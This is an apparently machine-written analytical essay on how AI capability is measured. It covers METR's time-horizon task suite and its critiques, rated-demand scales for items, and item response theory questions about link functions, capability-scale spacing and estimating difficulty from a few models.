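The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to over 20 hours. It consists of 66 very short software tasks (SWAA), 157 longer tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity (HCAST), and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Agents typically attempt each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt as passed or failed. Skilled professionals are timed on the same tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used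 an expert's estimate for those.

### Raw score and log horizon

If the task lengths in this suite are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and length determines how hard they are, the difficulty account predicts that an agent's raw score, the share of tasks it solves, will be about the share of tasks shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon should then add the same number of points, except near 0% and 100%.

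The tasks range from one second to at most 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings, so each doubling would add about 6 points if the tasks were evenly spread. In METR's data, raw score rises almost linearly with log horizon, by about 6 points per doubling. The suite therefore behaves like the evenly spread benchmark described earlier, whose score curve is a ramp with no steeper section in the middle.

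The line bends slightly near a score of 25%, where agents have solved most of the SWAA tasks and start to solve the HCAST ones. Below the bend, a doubling of the horizon adds fewer points. This could be because METR has fewer tasks per doubling of human time at the short end. If the 66 SWAA tasks cover roughly the first minute of human time, there are about 11 of them per doubling, compared with 15 for the rest of the suite. Each doubling would then add about 5 points below the bend and 6.6 above it.

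Some of the agreement follows from how the horizons are estimated. All the agents attempt the same tasks, so the number of tasks an agent solves nearly determines its estimated horizon, and the two almost have to rise together. The slope is more informative. If human time were only weakly related to success, β would be small, the estimated horizons would range far beyond the actual task lengths, and each doubling of the horizon would add much less than 6 points.

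### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance on each task with mixed results, about two thirds of the variance in its results would come from differences between tasks.

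Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length flatten METR's curve. In a hypothetical example, an agent has a one-hour horizon and a β of 2 on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. At every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks a quarter as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks four times as long.

| Task length | Success on easy third | Success on typical third | Success on hard third | Average |
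|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | 94% | 50% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 98% | 80% | 20% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 19% |

The averages almost exactly match a curve with β = 1, although β is 2 within each column, because the spread of difficulty flattens the curve, as it does for a whole benchmark. The agent's 50% horizon is an hour for both typical tasks and tasks chosen at random, because the easy and hard tasks balance at that length. But its 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes for typical tasks to about 16 minutes for tasks chosen at random.

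Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. If METR records an hour for a task that really takes 20 minutes, it will look like an unusually easy one-hour task. Barry estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four.

### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results with an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random component. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, and the latter figure matters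 for predicting success.

Moss's mistaken explanation was that METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, so its horizons apply only to typical tasks. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve approximates the last column of the table above and already includes the flattening. METR researchers pointed this out in the comments. Moss accepted that the horizons don't describe typical tasks, but doubted that they exactly describe random ones either.

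Errors in the human times are a plausible alternative explanation for the gap. Moss used a single spread of difficulty for all tasks, including those with only an estimated time, so the model treats errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had modeled the tasks with only estimated times separately from the rest, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents.

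A simpler check also favors METR. Barry fitted Claude Opus 4.6's success rates with a flexible curve that follows the average result at each task length, without assuming anything about how difficulty varies. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes from that curve and 70 from the logistic one. METR's 80% horizon therefore can't be ten times too long on the suite's own tasks, at least for this agent.

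### Barry's alternative curves

Barry found smaller problems with METR's estimates. A steep logistic curve implies that agents almost never fail trivial tasks, but they occasionally do. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon of the strongest agents. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

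Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In Barry's tests on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same β for every agent predicted best. This curve is close to the one-parameter model, with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages their times, raises horizons instead, by 28% to 47% according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all task lengths are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor, but the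 order of the tasks and the growth rate stay the same.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by modeling difficulty as a flexible rising curve of log time. The curve rose in a nearly straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

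Their curves predicted left-out tasks better than METR's formula with a shared β on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems were outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

The flat stretch covers nearly four doublings, so it should contain about a quarter of the suite if task lengths are evenly spread. These tasks are similarly difficult for AI systems. The distribution of difficulty for models can therefore have a bulge even when human times are evenly spread, and a score plotted against capability would climb fastest at that bulge. The bulge may also contribute to the bend near 25%, since agents reach the bulge soon after solving most of the SWAA tasks.

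The difficulty estimates in this analysis aren't fully independent of human time. The statistical model starts with the difficulty predicted from how long a task takes humans, then adjusts it to fit the results. When nearly every system solves a task or nearly every system fails it, the results give little information about its exact difficulty, so the estimate stays close to the prediction. This makes human time look like a somewhat better predictor of difficulty than it is.

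### Limits at long task lengths

Human time is hardest to use as a measure of difficulty for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent solves most of the suite, there are too few failures to determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

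With so few long tasks, length is also hard to separate from subject. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so an agent that is weak at cybersecurity would seem weak at tasks of that length. Barry found a similar problem with Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when he removed the public tasks. Nearly all the difference came from its high scores on RE-Bench tasks.

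Changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different difficulty distribution. If human time fully captured difficulty, replacing some tasks with others of the same length would make no systematic difference.

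METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

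METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less than a week, so the time a person needs for such tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a model will succeed.

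### Rating what an item demands

The second outside measure rates each item on several demands instead of giving it a single number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, one for each demand, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how much work it contains). Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the rubrics describe levels up to "5 or above", with three examples for each level.

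One of their examples is a classic psychology test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The volume scale separates the amount of work from the skill it requires. An exercise with ten simple additions, counted as right only if all ten are correct, has the same quantitative demand as one addition. It has a higher volume, which makes failure more likely, as in Ord's half-life account. METR tries to avoid such cases by choosing tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

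Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They tested 15 language models on the items. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of items solved against the demand level and used the curve to estimate the model's ability on that scale. These are item response curves with a rating on the horizontal axis. Items at the same level on one scale can differ on the other 17, which flattens each curve, just as differences between tasks of equal length flatten METR's.

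An ability estimated this way doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike one estimated with ordinary item response theory. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on each model's results to predict that model's success on single items. Each program's inputs were an item's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. These programs predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of the items, including fine-tuned language models. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks they hadn't seen in training, where a predictor that had only learned the quirks of familiar benchmarks would do badly.

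This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes items hard in general. But only the ratings are independent of the models' scores. The program still uses each model's successes to learn how much each demand matters, just as METR has to learn h and β. The rater was also a language model, so it may misjudge the same items that other language models find hard. Its agreement with human raters makes this less likely, though people can share a misjudgment too.

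### Predicting which items models solve first

On METR's software tasks, the time people take predicts the order of difficulty for AI fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian call the overall relationship strong, judging it by whether human time accounts for at least half of the variance in difficulty for AI. If it accounted for exactly half, and both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the longer of two randomly chosen tasks would be harder for AI 75% of the time, while a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

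That figure depends on the suite's wide range of task lengths, with many pairs differing by a factor of a hundred or more. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is almost useless for ranking difficulty. It is also a weaker predictor in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and a 2026 study that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

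Rated demands apply to more kinds of items, but they don't put items in a single order. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low. Another model with abilities of 1, 4, 2 and 2 should have a reasonable chance on this item, but would struggle with one that demands level 4 on the third scale, which the first model could solve. The order in which models become able to solve items therefore depends partly on what developers choose to improve. Making models larger should help with knowledge-heavy items first, while training them to reason should help more with items that need logic.

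Researchers could combine the two measures by rating METR's tasks on the 18 scales and checking whether the ratings explain why GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others. If they do, researchers could use the ratings, before any model attempts a task, to measure the difficulty that human time doesn't account for.

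## Whether the capability scale fixes the shape of the curve

Capability has no unit of measurement, unlike task length, which can be measured in minutes. This is a problem for explaining the S-shaped curve by item difficulty, because the claim that most items are of medium difficulty depends on distances along the capability scale. If researchers could just as well have spaced that scale differently, a benchmark's S-shape may reflect their choice of scale more than the items themselves.

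### The rescaling objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody observes capability directly. Researchers see which items each model solves, and from this they can at best put the models and items in order.
2. Any other numbers in the same order describe the results equally well. Stretching part of the scale moves models and items together, so every model keeps the same chance of solving every item.
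3. The stretch does change the distances between items, and with them the difficulty distribution. It changes the score curve to match, because the curve has the same horizontal axis.
4. Whether a curve is S-shaped, how steep it is and which way it leans all depend on those distances. For a single benchmark, these may therefore be facts about the scale.

The table lists five items that change from failed to solved, with their difficulties on three scales that rank them in the same order.

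| Item | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C | Score once solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −1.28 | 10 | 0.28 | 20% |
| Second | −0.52 | 30 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Third | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Fourth | 0.52 | 70 | 1.68 | 80% |
| Hardest | 1.28 | 90 | 3.60 | 100% |

On scale A the difficulties cluster in the middle, roughly in a bell curve. On scale B they are evenly spaced, and on scale C they have a long tail of hard items. With many items, the score would follow a symmetrical S on A, a straight ramp on B and a lopsided curve on C, but each model's score is the same on all three scales. Using the benchmark's own score as the capability scale would turn any curve into a straight line.

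Measures of how evenly a benchmark covers the range of difficulty have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues treat an even spread as the neutral default when nobody knows where along the difficulty axis two models differ. They prove that only an even spread guarantees that a benchmark will show the models' average difference, wherever on the axis that difference lies. But that average depends on how the axis is spaced, so changing the spacing changes which benchmark counts as neutral. If the difficulties in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average distance from an even spread is 0.02 on scale A, 0 on B and 0.15 on C. Sun and colleagues highlight distances of 0.10 or more, which would include this benchmark only on scale C.

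### Lewis's argument about Epoch AI's scale

The objection may also apply to Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks and gives definite distances between models. In an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis argues that those distances come from the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

Epoch AI uses a logistic link for every benchmark, shifted by the benchmark's difficulty and stretched by its slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, compared with a model that scores 27%, a model that scores 50% is one unit ahead and a model that scores 88% is three units ahead. The formula implies that on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%.

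If progress in AI slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty, scores could keep rising at the old pace. Lewis accepts that Epoch AI's model can detect this, because the newer benchmarks would get higher slopes. But this depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from the shift and stretch. Without that assumption, steady progress and differently shaped curves could explain the same scores.

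There are good reasons to doubt that all benchmarks share one curve shape. The collection that Ho and colleagues analyzed includes rubric scores for writing and average progress through games, as well as percentages of right answers. Under the difficulty account, a benchmark with a tail of hard items should also follow a different curve from one with evenly spread items. Using one link for all benchmarks assumes that their difficulty distributions, once blurred by the items' own curves, all have the same shape. Epoch AI's scale therefore can't serve as a neutral axis for testing whether a benchmark's difficulties form a bell curve.

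Dropping the assumption leads to something like Mokken scaling, a form of item response theory that doesn't specify the shape of the items' curves. It requires only that a more capable model has at least as good a chance as a less capable one of getting each item right. A stricter version also requires that the items' curves never cross, so that the order of difficulty is the same for all models. Mokken scaling ranks the models, and the stricter version also ranks the items, but neither version measures how far apart they are.

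Even the order of AI models on the capability scale can depend on the statistical model. *Position* (2025), a paper about theories of capability, notes that under item response theory, two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. It contrasts this with treating accuracy itself as the ability.

### Link functions that fit equally well

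In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tested the choice of link by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two explained almost the same share of the variation. Both versions had 253 free parameters and did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests predictions of scores left out of the fit. The line had a slightly smaller average error, while the S-curve had the better AIC, a standard measure of fit.

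The two links still imply different distances between models' capabilities. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same benchmark. The second gain in capability is 1.7 times the first with the logistic link, but 0.8 times the first with the straight line. From these scores alone, an analyst using the logistic link would report that progress had sped up, while one using the straight line would report that it had slowed down. Each fit in the appendix also applies a single shape to all the benchmarks, so the appendix tests which shape to use but not whether the benchmarks share one.

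Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro to see whether the newer test behaves like the old one made harder by a constant amount. If it does, a plot of the new scores against the old, both converted to the right scale, should have a slope of 1.

| Scale for the scores | Slope of MMLU-Pro against MMLU |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logistic link) | 0.98 |
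| Probit (normal ogive) | 1.04 |
| Raw score | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

The benchmarks look equally steep on the first two scales, but MMLU-Pro scores rise about 31% faster on the raw scale. With six models, even the log-odds result is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 models.

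The choice of link probably matters less for the broad trend. Lewis compared the models' values on Epoch AI's index with their ranks, which preserve the order of the models but not the distances between them, and found a correlation of about 0.97. He concludes that another reasonable link would change the gaps between particular models but have little effect on the overall trend.

The correlation of 0.97 supports that reply less than it seems to. Values drawn from a normal distribution have a correlation of about 0.98 with their own ranks, so 0.97 mainly shows that the models aren't spread out in a strange way. Ranks are also a poor standard of comparison, because a developer that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the top rank by 99 places without making its final model any better.

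### Items that share a curve

A stronger reply is that the items can supply the missing distances. Stanford AIMS Lab explains in its textbook chapter that this works if a model's chance of success depends only on the gap θ − b between its ability and the item's difficulty, through one rising curve that all the items share. Researchers don't have to know the curve's shape in advance. Equal gaps between models must then mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, which fixes all the distances apart from the choice of zero and unit. Stretching part of the scale would violate the shared-curve assumption by making some items' curves wider than others.

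One can check this requirement without choosing a scale. In the invented results below, larger models do better on every item, and every model does worse on each successive item.

| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Mid-size model | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Large model | 80% | 70% | 50% |

The large model does better on the medium item than the mid-size model does on the easy one (70% versus 65%), so the step from mid-size to large outweighs the step from easy to medium. The mid-size model also does better on the hard item than the small model does on the medium one (40% versus 35%), so the step from small to mid-size outweighs the step from medium to hard. Together, these results imply that the large model should do better on the hard item than the small model does on the easy one, but it does worse (50% versus 60%). No combination of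 scale and shared curve can produce this table, even though the order of models and items is consistent.

Psychometricians call the condition that fails here double cancellation. Researchers can check it directly by running each language model a thousand times on each item, which would measure its success rates to within a couple of percentage points. They can therefore test the claim that capability has no natural distances for a given set of items and models.

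If the items share one curve, and the number of right answers contains all the information that the results give about capability, then the curve must be logistic, which gives the one-parameter model. Anyone who summarizes a benchmark by its average score alone implicitly accepts the second condition.

However, real items often differ in discrimination, as they did on ARC Challenge. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the two-parameter model still gives distances in that case, but only because it assumes a particular form for the curve.

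If slopes can vary between tasks, success rates don't determine the capability scale, as METR's formula shows. With β = 1, an agent with time horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). If capability is the logarithm of h, all tasks have the same logistic curve, shifted left or right. If capability is h itself, all tasks still share one curve, but it is stretched in proportion to the task's length. Both scales predict the same success rates, so only the requirement of equal slopes favors the logarithm. But the choice of scale changes the size of improvements. On the logarithmic scale, going from a two-hour horizon to a four-hour one is as big a step as going from one hour to two, while on the other scale it is twice as big.

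Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the scale measures capability. A coding benchmark could order models perfectly by how much of it they had memorized. And researchers could make almost any results pass by deleting enough of the items that don't fit.

### Axes with their own units

Calendar time, compute and human working time don't depend on a link function. Scores on GPQA Diamond took 2.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of the range above guessing, however the capability scale is spaced. The objection is therefore much weaker for someone who wants to know when a benchmark will saturate.

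Even with a unit for capability, the curve's shape still depends on whether scores are plotted against compute or log compute. Time alone can't explain an S-shaped curve either. If scores on one benchmark rise fastest in 2024, the items solved that year may be unusually similar in difficulty, or capability may have grown unusually fast. If the capability scale can be chosen freely, these are two descriptions of the same scores.

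Comparing benchmarks can separate the effect of the capability scale's spacing from the effect of the benchmarks themselves. When one benchmark's scores level off while another's climb, as MMLU's and GPQA Diamond's did in 2024, changing the spacing of their shared capability scale can't remove the difference, so it must come from the benchmarks, for example from where their items lie on the scale.

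Measurements of human time give some outside support to the distances on Epoch AI's capability scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures and keeping the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In their fit, each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so equal steps on Epoch AI's scale roughly match equal ratios of human time.

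Whether equal ratios are the right standard is partly a matter of judgment. Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, which he finds implausible. On the line fitted by Ho and colleagues, the same upgrade equals about 0.24 units, or five months of progress at the usual rate.

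Even when capability is measured in minutes, changing the tasks can widen the gaps between models. For seven models that METR measured with both its old and its new task suite, Costa compared the new time horizons with the old ones on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would typically have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one.

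### Claims that survive rescaling

A useful rule from Stanford AIMS Lab is that a numerical statement is meaningful if it stays true under every change of scale that the evidence allows. The table applies this rule to claims about benchmark curves.

| What researchers need to know | Claims they can then make |
|---|---|
| Only the order of models and items | One item is harder than another. If items flip, a model's score is the share of items easier than its capability. Two benchmarks' curves cross. One benchmark's rise lies entirely inside another's. |
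| Distances on the capability scale | A score curve against capability is an S and not a ramp. Difficulties have one peak or a long tail. Capability growth has sped up. One benchmark is steeper than another that rises in a different part of the scale. |
| A measured axis, such as time or compute | A score took two years to rise. Scores follow an S against log compute. |

The order of capabilities is enough to tell whether ARC-AGI or WeirdML scores rise over a narrower range. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, ARC-AGI scores rise from 10% to 90% between about 135 and 156 points of capability, and WeirdML scores between about 118 and 173. The first range lies inside the second, so ARC-AGI's rise is narrower on every scale that keeps the order. The ratio of the two curves' slopes at any given capability is also the same on every smooth scale. At 145.4 points, the difficulty of both benchmarks, ARC-AGI's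 curve is about 2.6 times as steep as WeirdML's.

Stretching the capability scale also leaves the between-item share of the variance unchanged, because that share depends only on one model's success rates. It does change the estimates of how much shorter a score's climb would be if every item flipped abruptly from failure to success, because those estimates assume a scale on which item curves are normal ogives. Predictions for particular models and items stay the same, because a stretch gives the models and items new numbers without changing any predicted success rate. Predicting success rates on hard items from those on easy ones is therefore a better test of the difficulty account than the shape of any single curve.

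Claims that progress is accelerating are among the most sensitive to the choice of capability scale. Lewis suggests that an uneven scale could explain why METR's horizons started growing faster in 2024. The growth rate changed at the switch from the short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones. If success on the longer tasks rises more sharply with capability, steady progress would look like a speed-up at that point.

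He expects a sharper rise because long tasks chain many short steps together. By the earlier calculation, chaining ten steps shortens the climb on a single task by only about a quarter, if success on each step is logistic in capability. That could produce a modest bend, but a doubling of the growth rate would need another cause as well.

### Recovering difficulties from a limited set of models

The rescaling objection grants that researchers know the order of models and items. With too few models, they may not know even that.

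An item's difficulty is easiest to estimate from models that sometimes solve it and sometimes fail. Suppose 12 models each attempt an item once, and their known capabilities are spread evenly from three units below the item's difficulty to three units above it. Under the one-parameter model, the typical error in the estimated difficulty is about 0.75 units. If half the models are instead three units below the item's difficulty and half are three units above it, the error rises to about 1.4, more than the difficulty spread of 1.2 in the earlier examples. Testing several old, small models and several new, large ones can easily produce such clusters.

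Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems in simulations, where the true values are known. They took realistic item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated results under three common item response models, and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

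- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that make the results most probable, averaged over an assumed distribution of capability.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are.
- Variational inference replaces that exact calculation with a faster approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses neural networks to estimate the properties of models and items together.

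Classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities weren't normally distributed. Difficulty estimates are therefore most trustworthy when the benchmark is of manageable size and has been run on many models whose capabilities are well spread over the range. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items but results from only a few dozen models.

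*Lost in Benchmarks?* is close to the worst case, with more than 40,000 items and only 12 models. Zhou and colleagues used a pseudo-Siamese network, and their ceilings for GPQA Diamond were so low that later models exceeded them. Based on the simulations, we would expect this kind of error.

The number of models matters most for items that every model solves or every model fails, which have no finite difficulty estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that such items are more likely when the set of models is small. If each model has a 95% chance of solving an item, 12 models will all solve it more than half the time, but 192 models, the number in the same study, almost never will.

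Sun and colleagues also used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks, but they added extra models at both ends of the capability range and ran each model repeatedly. In the example of 12 evenly spread models, 32 attempts each would cut the error from 0.75 to about 0.13. They also left out each model in turn and found that the difficulty estimates stayed stable, so it is unlikely that any one model distorted the results. This check can't rule out a weakness that most of the 12 share, because each comparison still includes the other 11.

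Much larger collections exist. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the item curves for metabench, a shortened set of six benchmarks, were fitted to more than 5,000 model records. But if many of those records come from slightly altered copies of the same few models, they provide much less independent evidence about difficulty than records from the same number of unrelated models would.
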